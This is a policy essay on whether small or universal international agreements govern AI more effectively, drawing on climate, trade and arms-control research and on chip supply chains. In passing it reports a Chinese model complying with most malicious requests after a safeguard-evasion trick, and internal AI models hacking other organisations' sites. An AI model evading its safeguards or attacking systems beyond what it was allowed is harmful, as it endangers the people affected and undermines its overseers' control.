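# Small groups or all nations: inclusiveness and effectiveness in international AI agreements

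## The choice between small and universal agreements

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) range from understandings between two governments to texts that nearly every state has adopted. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Four days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Meanwhile, United Nations (UN) diplomats were preparing the second session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members that will meet in New York in May 2027, according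 to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

States that want rules for advanced AI have to decide whom to negotiate with. A handful of governments can often settle terms quickly, but the states they leave out may ignore the rules or work against them. Talks open to every state take longer, and terms that 190 governments will accept may require little of any of them. The choice is awkward for AI because so few countries build the technology. Companies in the United States and China, the leading AI states, make the most capable models, but those models also affect the middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) and every other country.

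### Universal, minilateral, plurilateral, club

A universal agreement is open to all states on formally equal terms. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted one, the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time and had still not adopted the text by March 2024, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For effectiveness, participation means how many of the states that matter to a problem have joined, so an agreement with many signatories can still have poor participation if a leading AI state is missing.

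A minilateral agreement is one among a small number of states chosen for their power, interest or like-mindedness. One example is the code of conduct for AI developers that the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies released in 2023. The term is used more loosely for larger groups. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 was minilateral in that Britain chose the guests, but the 28 countries that took part, including China, were a large group for the term.

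A plurilateral agreement is one that some members of a larger organisation make within or alongside it. Robert Falkner's *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (2015) describes an example from the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen, where two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then met separately and wrote the short Copenhagen Accord, which the full UN process later incorporated into its agreements. Writers on AI sometimes use the word differently. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* applies "plurilateral" to the American-led supply-chain group of 24 countries plus the European Union (EU) and Taiwan, although that group is not part of a larger organisation.

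A club, whatever its size, gives its member states benefits that it can withhold from other states. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade pact, began with 23 countries that gave one another lower tariffs, access to markets and a way to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which grew out of the GATT, is still a club even though most of the world's states belong to it, because it can withhold benefits from the rest. The G7's code for AI developers offers very few such benefits, since any company anywhere can read and follow it.

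### Naím's magic number

The popular case for small groups dates from *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy* by the journalist Moisés Naím. He called the attempt to get nearly 200 countries to agree a fool's errand. He pointed out that the last successful world trade deal dated from 1994 and the last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation from 1995. By 2009, 184 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but the United States, the largest polluter after China, had not. Naím proposed negotiating among the smallest number of countries needed to make the greatest difference to a given problem, which he called the magic number.

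| Problem | Number of countries | Which countries, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 | The Group of Twenty (G20), with 85 percent of the world economy |
| Climate change | About 20 | The top polluters, with 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Nuclear proliferation | 21 | Recognised and de facto nuclear states, and several other concerned powers |
| African poverty | About 12 | The major donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need |
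| HIV/AIDS | 19 | The countries with nearly two thirds of AIDS-related deaths |

The political economist Miles Kahler had already coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). Kahler's definition, which Falkner quotes, was "governance through great power collaboration". Naím's version is more flexible, because the members change with the problem, but it is also vaguer about what qualifies a state for membership. The top polluters would be included because they cause the problem, whereas the 19 countries with the most AIDS deaths would be included because they suffer from it. A meeting of those 19 might not include the governments with money for treatment. The proposed number of members can also vary widely for a single problem, and the climate proposals that Falkner collected range from two members to twenty.

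Naím expected excluded countries to denounce small-group deals as undemocratic and exclusionary. He answered that such deals should stay open to any country willing to follow the original group's rules, and that they could serve as the foundation for more inclusive deals later. On whether outsiders would join, he wrote of trade, "Presumably, many would." His essay gives no evidence for this, and late joiners would be accepting rules they had not helped write. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a reply published the same month, criticized Naím and the bloggers who answered him for almost entirely ignoring questions of law and norms.

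Having the right members does not guarantee a deal. Naím had chosen the G20 as the right group for a trade agreement, but four years later the title of his commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) called it a sad sign of an uncooperative world. He still offered minilateralism as a way forward. Even two governments can disagree too much to reach a deal. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

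### Four meanings of "effective"

Naím's case against universal talks is mostly about speed. He counts the years since the last big agreement. People who call small groups "more effective" may mean that they reach agreement faster, or they may mean any of three other things. An agreement can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

Small groups have sometimes moved quickly from the start of talks to a settled text. The GATT's members, for example, completed five rounds of trade talks in its first twenty years. Large bodies often decide by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no member formally objects, so one government can hold up all the others.

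The depth of an agreement is how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A government that promises to do what it already planned to do has made a shallow promise, however strict the wording. Depth is hard to measure because it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement. The small group behind the Copenhagen Accord reached a deal quickly once it met, but in Falkner's view it succeeded because it avoided the hardest issues, especially how the main emitters would divide the burden of cutting emissions.

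Compliance is whether states do what they promised. High compliance can be a bad sign, since shallow agreements are the easiest to comply with. States may comply less with an agreement because it requires them to make substantial changes.

Most people ultimately care about the effect on the problem, such as fewer emissions or fewer dangerous AI systems in careless hands. Suppose that ten middle powers agreed within a month to stop their own companies from training the riskiest models, that the companies had been about to train them, and that every government kept its word. The agreement would be fast, deep and well obeyed, but American and Chinese companies could carry on as before. Effects are also hard to trace. Charlotte Unger (2026), in *Climate club politics*, notes that researchers often struggle to attribute emissions cuts to any particular club.

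If Naím's 20 top polluters, which produce 75 percent of emissions, agreed to cut theirs by 10 percent and complied, world emissions would fall by 7.5 percent. A universal agreement with perfect compliance would do better only if it cut emissions by more than 7.5 percent on average. If it required just 2 percent from each country, world emissions would fall by only 2 percent. But if a third of the small group's cut reappeared as extra emissions in other countries, the group's net reduction would drop to 5 percent. Leaving countries out could matter more for AI, because a single unrestrained developer might do damage that an average would not reveal, whereas carbon emissions add up across countries.

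### Why outsiders can undo an agreement

Economists start from the idea of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. If restraint by AI developers prevents an engineered pandemic, people in every country are safer, including countries that gave up nothing. Governments are therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A government free rides on AI safety if it lets its companies skip expensive tests and relies on the tests required of companies elsewhere to keep the world safe.

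A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. One example would be early warning, shared among member governments, of software flaws that AI systems have discovered. Clubs look attractive because they give states a selfish reason to join. Falkner argues that the GATT worked this way because its members stood to gain from freer trade fairly soon, and the gains went largely to them. Climate talks, by contrast, are mostly about dividing up costs, and no group can keep a stable climate for itself. AI involves both kinds of benefit. A group can easily withhold access to chips and models, but it cannot easily withhold protection from a catastrophe, so it might offer access to states that help prevent one. It is unclear whether access would be a large enough incentive, and Falkner doubts that similar side benefits could do much to secure cooperation on climate.

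Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. For example, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice in November 2026. Leakage is worse for an agreement's members than free riding, because a free rider may do nothing, whereas leakage is caused by the members' own rule.

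### The right to rule and the belief in it

Normative legitimacy is a body's moral right to make rules for those it governs. Sociological legitimacy is the belief among those governed that it has that right. A body can have either kind without the other, so evidence of one does not establish the other. For example, a poll could show that most governments accept a G7 rule on AI, but a philosopher could still object that the people living under the rule had no voice in it.

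Unger gives the example of a club dominated by G7 countries setting a standard for "clean steel". If the standard became the norm in practice, it could put producers in the global South at a disadvantage, though their governments had no part in shaping it. Defenders of small groups also make a moral argument. As the Carnegie Council (2013) summarised it, fairness sometimes has to give way to the greater good, and an undemocratic deal on climate change is better than no deal. Falkner distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from fair and inclusive procedure, from output legitimacy, which comes from getting results. An undemocratic deal gives up some input legitimacy for output legitimacy, so the argument for it depends on results and fails if the excluded states refuse to go along and the problem stays as it was.

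### A claim the evidence can test

The tradeoff is an empirical claim that, for a given problem, adding states to an agreement makes its terms slower to negotiate or less demanding, while leaving states out makes the agreement less effective because of what those states then do.

Either part of this claim could be false. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer attract nearly every state and achieve high compliance, so broad agreements are not always weak. Unger finds that real climate clubs, such as the one the G7 launched in 2022, rarely adopt concrete or numeric goals and struggle to deliver more than the UN talks do. Comparisons across fields can also mislead, which is why the claim includes the phrase "for a given problem". The early GATT was small, but it also dealt with gains rather than burdens, so its record cannot show how much of its success came from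 its size.

What exclusion costs depends on how outsiders respond. Four responses cover most of the cases:

- *Defection.* The outsider carries on with the activity that members have restricted, or resists the rule openly. When the EU planned to bring foreign airlines into its carbon trading scheme, the United States, China and India challenged the plan.
- *Resentful compliance.* The outsider follows the rule because ignoring it would cost too much, and goes on disputing the group's right to make it. A steel exporter that meets a foreign standard in order to keep its customers is in this position.
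- *A rival group.* The outsider builds or joins a competing body. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* warns of alternative bodies that undermine the original ones, a danger it considers particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. Universal agreements can provoke rivals as well: the Bush administration set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership as an alternative to Kyoto.
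- *Accession.* The outsider joins. The 23 founders of the GATT had become 161 members of its successor by April 2015. Some groups offer graduated membership, in which rights and duties grow as a state meets set conditions.

A state can respond in more than one of these ways at once, such as by complying with a rule while helping to build a rival group, and its actions are better evidence of its response than its statements. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese newspaper commentary, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". This is plainly resentment, but a government might have used the same words whether it went on to defect, comply or found its own group. Whether the state was free to join also matters. The United States chose to stay out of Kyoto, so its conduct reveals little about how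 a country behaves when others exclude it.

Naím was counting on more countries joining these small agreements. Unger observes that clubs become more representative as they grow, but they also take in more diverse interests and reach decisions more slowly, and many end up with much the same difficulties as the UN negotiations they were meant to bypass.

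## Why small groups agree on more, and what they leave out

Clubs slow down as they grow partly because the number of pairs of members rises faster than the number of members. Ten states form 45 pairs, while the UN's 193 members form 18,528. Most of those pairs have nothing to settle, but Falkner notes that negotiators in a small group have fewer national circumstances to accommodate and fewer side deals to strike. They can also match concessions on one issue more precisely with concessions on another. He adds that the early GATT talks took place away from public attention, which helped shield them from industries that wanted to keep their tariffs. That advantage comes from privacy rather than size, so a small group loses it if a member briefs the press.

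Cheating may also be easier to spot in small groups. Suppose states of equal size agree to cut pollution by the same amount, and inspectors can measure only the total. If one state in a group of ten makes no cut, the group misses its target by a tenth. In a group of 193, the shortfall is about half of one percent, which could easily be a measurement error.

The size of a group matters much less when inspectors can check each party directly. Until 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see in port. Compliance became almost perfect, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate,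 which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. No country had to leave the agreement for this to work. Small groups do not always monitor their members well, and Falkner notes that the Asia-Pacific Partnership failed to set up a comprehensive monitoring system.

The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote, in a line that Falkner quotes, that "the larger the group, the farther it will fall short" of supplying the best amount of a collective good. A state bears the full burden of its own restraint but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share tends to shrink as the group grows.

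Olson made an exception for what he called privileged groups, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the full cost alone. If monitoring dangerous technology costs 3 and one state would gain 5 from it, that state will pay regardless of what the others do. The group would still be privileged if a hundred small states joined. Olson's argument therefore supports bringing in the states with the most at stake more strongly than it supports keeping the others out.

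### One refusal is enough

Under a consensus rule, each additional member is another government that can block a draft. If each state independently accepts a draft with probability 0.99, the probability that all n states accept it is 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of states | Chance that all accept | Chance that at most one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Over 99% |
| 28 | 75% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
| 193 | 14% | 42% |

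For 193 states to have the same 90 percent chance of agreeing as ten, each would have to accept the text with a probability of about 99.95 percent. Allowing a text to pass despite one objection would greatly improve the chance of agreement, and requiring only a three-quarters majority would make success practically certain.

Real governments do not decide independently, though. Allies and regional groups coordinate their positions, and if the 193 states followed ten leaders, the chance of agreement would return to 90 percent. A small country may also dislike being the only one to object. But one refusal can encourage others, and a government that knows its consent is essential may hold out for a concession. The calculation also treats the draft as fixed, whereas diplomats usually rewrite it until nobody objects. That helps explain how all 193 members of UNESCO could adopt a text on AI ethics,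 but rewriting takes time and may weaken the text.

The political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. When all the significant parties must agree and they judge a measure only on its own merits, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

The law concerns a group's most reluctant member, so group size matters only because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one. Suppose that the biggest emissions cut each government would accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Among ten governments picked at random, the lowest figure would average about 9 percent. Among 193, it would average about half of one percent. A group made up only of enthusiasts would agree on larger cuts than either, but the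 reluctant governments are often the ones whose conduct matters most. Falkner argues that leaving reluctant major emitters out of a climate agreement makes it easier to reach but reduces its effect on emissions.

Underdal later narrowed the law so that only "pivotal" states, those indispensable to an agreement, have a veto. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) notes that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States. But a treaty can take effect without a state whose participation is needed to solve the problem.

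Hovi and Sprinz also explain why the least enthusiastic party does not always win. Some bodies vote by majority, although less often than their rules allow. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity and consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of those that states used in practice. Governments can also isolate a reluctant state by compensating the countries that side with it. European governments did this in the 1980s when Britain opposed limits on pollution from large power plants, and Britain gave way once it was isolated.

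A veto can protect ambitious rules too. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could block their removal. A demanding AI agreement might be hard to pass by consensus, but a government would find it just as hard to weaken the agreement later.

### Four states out of a hundred

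Without a consensus rule, a reluctant state cannot block the others, but it can still stay out and free ride. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no outside authority can enforce. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by quitting and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple example, 100 identical states can each provide one unit of restraint. Each unit gives every state, including the provider, a benefit of 1, but the provider loses 3.5 by providing it. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all 100 acted, each would gain 100 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5, or 9,650 in total.

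Now suppose that some of the states form an agreement and do whatever is best for them as a group. With three members, the group gains 3 and loses 3.5 from each unit of restraint, so they do nothing. With four members, the group gains 4 from each unit, so all four act. Each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. The 96 outsiders receive 4 each and give up nothing. The members gain 2 in total and the outsiders gain 384, for a sum of 386, or 4 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

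None of the four wants to leave. If one did, the remaining three would no longer benefit from restraint and would stop, and the state that left would drop from 0.5 to zero. A fifth state has no reason to join. It already receives 4 as an outsider, and as a member it would receive 5 but give up 3.5, leaving it with 1.5. Any larger group would lose members for the same reason. A member of a group of 50 has a net gain of 46.5, but if it left, the other 49 would continue and it would receive 49 without restraining itself.

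The stable group is larger when restraint costs more, because more members are needed to make it worthwhile. At a cost of 90.5 per unit, 91 states would form a stable group, but even full cooperation would then be worth only 950. In this example, large agreements form when there is little to gain from them. Barrett similarly concluded that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without them.

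The example explains why small agreements survive, but it makes a weak case for them, since the four members collect so little of the possible gain. The outsiders are eight times better off than the members, which reverses the usual complaint about exclusion. Governments that resent being left out of AI talks usually want access to technology or a say over the rules, and the example includes neither.

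The states might try to prevent free riding by agreeing that the treaty will take effect only if all 100 sign. Each would then choose between a gain of 96.5 and nothing. But if one refused, the other 99 would each have to give up a gain of 95.5 to keep to that rule, so the state that refused could reasonably expect them to go ahead without it. Barrett's second model allows only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate, and the result is much the same.

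Changing the assumptions, such as by penalizing outsiders or asking less of members, can produce larger groups. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, members do only part of what would be best for the group, and a coalition that starts small can become large over time. This involves a familiar tradeoff between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

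### Promises that are easy to keep

States mostly keep their treaty promises despite the temptation to free ride, and some scholars have taken this as a sign that international agreements need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied with the story of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She attends concerts there and in a rival district that kept its funding, and hears about equally few mistakes in both. She may not have noticed that her own district's orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

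They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they require longer retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, which closely matched what both sides already planned to build, so the agreement was shallow even though it had only two parties. Downs and colleagues also doubted the early Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified it. The protocol's good compliance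 record is therefore weaker evidence for deep universal agreements than it looks.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the fleets of five powers, was much more ambitious. It also had some of the worst compliance problems in arms control. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, even though it had only four other navies to watch.

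These are selected cases, and they bear more directly on enforcement than on the number of members. Downs and colleagues suggested that a group might exclude states that would often need to break the rules, so that the remaining members could set stricter rules and enforce them. But they said they did not know whether governments face a choice between depth and a broad community of states.

### Different terms for different members

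The founders of several postwar institutions acted as though these could work with many members. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes the requirements for joining the GATT, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as low enough that weaker and poorer states could hope to join. States at large conferences can also reduce the number of separate bargainers by negotiating as a group. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that began in 1986, Australia and other farm exporters negotiated as the Cairns Group. Some scholars cited by Kahler thought the group gave middle powers real influence, while another found that the great powers still dominated.

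States in coalitions can still disagree over terms. Kahler notes that only fourteen developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol by 1989, and he thought the agreement was under real threat. One way to bring in reluctant states is to ask less of them than of others.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argued that the tradeoff between broad membership and deep commitments usually comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven states, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, vote on a single pollution limit for all of them, a simple majority will settle on the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five cleanest states take part, they will settle on the stricter limit preferred by the third, so letting in dirtier states weakens the rule for everyone.

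In Gilligan's model, each state can have a different limit. He gives an example with four light polluters and one heavy polluter, in which a light polluter proposes the treaty.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three light polluters | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
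| All five states | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Adding the heavy polluter to the treaty leads most of the other states to cut pollution more. They benefit from its cut, so the proposer can demand deeper cuts from them and they will still be willing to sign. The proposer cuts slightly less, but total pollution is more than a third lower than under the four-state treaty.

However, the heavy polluter would be better off staying out while the other four make cuts. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. The threat to have no treaty unless everyone joins is the same one that looked hard to believe in the 100-state example. Gilligan shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the terms for everyone else, but he doesn't show that it would choose to join if the others could go ahead without it.

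Tailored terms also bring back the extra bargaining that small groups were supposed to avoid. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because states have different compliance costs. Separate agreements can match each state's costs, but states then have to negotiate all of them.

Sometimes an agreement cannot set different terms for different members. Gilligan's examples include the euro, since countries that share a currency also share a money supply, and the European Community's common external tariff, which forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken and led the United States to retaliate. In other cases terms could differ, but one weak member would undermine the agreement. If several countries hold copies of a dangerous AI model, strict security in most of them is of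 little use when a thief can steal the model from the country with the weakest security.

*Club-in-the-club*, by Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, studies organisations where a less committed member can hold back the rest in this way. It argues that such organisations can still achieve more under unanimity than their least committed members would like, because the keener members can threaten to form an inner club and the others may then agree to do more rather than be left behind. The threat of a small group can therefore strengthen a universal agreement even if the group never forms.

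### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether demanding treaties deter countries from ratifying. They coded the texts of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They controlled for how long each treaty had been open and the kind of problem it addressed.

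| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance available to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

The result for targets supports the tradeoff, but the results for monitoring and enforcement do not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a global treaty to attract more members, especially if they offer help with the costs. The 648 percent figure, which means about seven and a half times as many ratifications, probably overstates the effect of money alone, because diplomats may be most likely to include aid for developing countries in treaties they already expect most of the world to join.

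The study also measures depth only roughly. It recorded whether a treaty had a feature, so a token inspection scheme counted the same as an intrusive one. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most of the enforcement provisions were nominal. Numerical targets can be shallow too. The sample also contains only completed treaties, so it leaves out any proposal so demanding that the talks collapsed.

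Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that larger groups of countries agree on less when they first make a trade agreement, because their preferences vary more. They expect this tradeoff to disappear in follow-up agreements. If the same holds for AI, a small group's advantage would be greatest when writing the first set of rules.

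The number of countries that ratify a treaty can also be much larger than the number that take on its main obligations. The Kyoto Protocol was open to every country, but only 37 had binding emissions targets in its first period, according to *Climate change mitigation* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2016). Those countries produced around 20 percent of global emissions, and their targets required an average cut of about 5 percent from 1990 levels.

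## How many states an AI agreement needs

The 37 countries with Kyoto targets produced too little of the world's emissions for their cuts to do much about climate change. A single country could solve some global problems, while others would need all 193. Barrett, who had modelled self-enforcing agreements in the 1990s, sorted global problems by how many countries they require in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

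Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best effort, since one country with the right rocket can save everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of efforts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

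Suppose three states make efforts of 10, 4 and 1. The world gets 10 if only the best effort counts, 15 if efforts add up, and 1 if only the weakest counts. If the two stronger states form a group and double their efforts, the first two results rise to 20 and 29, but the third stays at 1 because the weakest state's effort hasn't changed.

### Where AI problems fit

| AI problem | Closest type | Whose participation matters |
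|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best effort | Whoever finds a working method and shares it |
| Limits on frontier training | Weakest participant | Every state where someone could train a dangerous model |
| Incident reporting | Sum of efforts | Mainly the United States and China |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Weakest participant | Every state whose developers could release a dangerous model |
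| Military use | Weakest participant | The nine nuclear-armed states for launch decisions, many more for drones |

If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control advanced models and publishes it, every developer can use it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that both leading AI states publish such research, and suggests that the United States might gain from doing so even if China did not. But a published method protects people only once developers adopt it. Researchers had published ways of training models to refuse malicious requests years before US government testers tried DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, it complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models,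 according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude.

Limits on frontier training require states to refrain from something, a kind of cooperation that Barrett covers in a separate chapter. They resemble the smallpox problem because one reckless project could cause a catastrophe. Unlike with smallpox, however, some states cannot be the weak link because they have no means of training a frontier model.

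Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because after a single release anyone in the world can download the model and remove its safeguards. Incident reports, by contrast, are useful even if only some states share them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and two governments sharing such reports would cover most frontier companies. A missing report from elsewhere would usually matter little, unless it contained the first warning of a new kind of failure.

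For military uses of AI, the number of states an agreement needs depends on the weapon. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Armed drones need far less computing power, and Anthropic reports that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

### Why scarce chips keep the number small

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips for frontier training. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues from this that no country outside a coalition of the United States, China and their close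 allies could make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

China is trying to build its own supply chain. Anthropic cites an analysis that projected Huawei's chips would provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those production figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies also train on, partly through loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington closed the loopholes. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so its choice of estimates calls for some caution.

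The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. An OpenAI model had passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April, according to a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so they probably trail by at least as much. The best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as it did before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so a six-month gap now represents more progress than it once did.

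Training limits could therefore start with the two leading AI states and the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies control most of what a newcomer would need.

### How better algorithms add states

Developers keep finding training methods that reach the same ability with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power these models took.

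Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's older H100 manages. A developer would need about 29,000 chips for a training run of 100 days. At a sixfold gain each year, the requirement would shrink like this:

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
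|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

After three years the job would fit on 17 servers of eight chips each, which a university could house. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, 1,100 chips would be enough by then. If an agreement's members were at first the only states able to cross the line, outsiders would gradually become able to cross it too. If each such outsider had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, twenty of them would create a 64 percent chance of at least one disaster that year.

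The table's figures depend on outsiders learning the better methods. Anthropic argues that finding these methods takes a lot of computing power, because developers discover them by running experiments. States with few chips would mostly have to read, copy or steal what the leaders had learned. Running a model also takes chips, so a state that trained a dangerous model on 130 chips could run far fewer copies than a state with a million. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

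This means secrecy also affects how many states an agreement needs. In its proposal for an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had reasoned that developers could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figures undermine this reasoning, since unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. Another reader replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may well have used more.

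States could instead limit models' abilities directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Inspectors would also need access to a company's models to measure loss, whereas they can learn a good deal about chips from sales records and power use.

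### MIRI's case for incomplete adoption

MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. MIRI accepts that one incautious project outside the treaty could cancel out the members' restraint, and that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail because the country in second place would catch up and continue. It argues that a coalition can still leave some states out if those states cannot get the chips needed to build superintelligence.

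Members would gather their chips into monitored clusters and check what ran on them, including work for customers abroad. They would deny non-members new chips and chipmaking equipment, while the chips that non-members already owned wore out or became obsolete. To limit the loss of skilled people to non-members, they would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere and pay former AI developers to do safer work. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters.

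The coalition would be a club that rewards members with access to its computing clusters. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. Any state moving towards superintelligence, member or not, would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. MIRI's penalties are an attempt to reverse the result in the 100-state example, where outsiders did eight times better than members.

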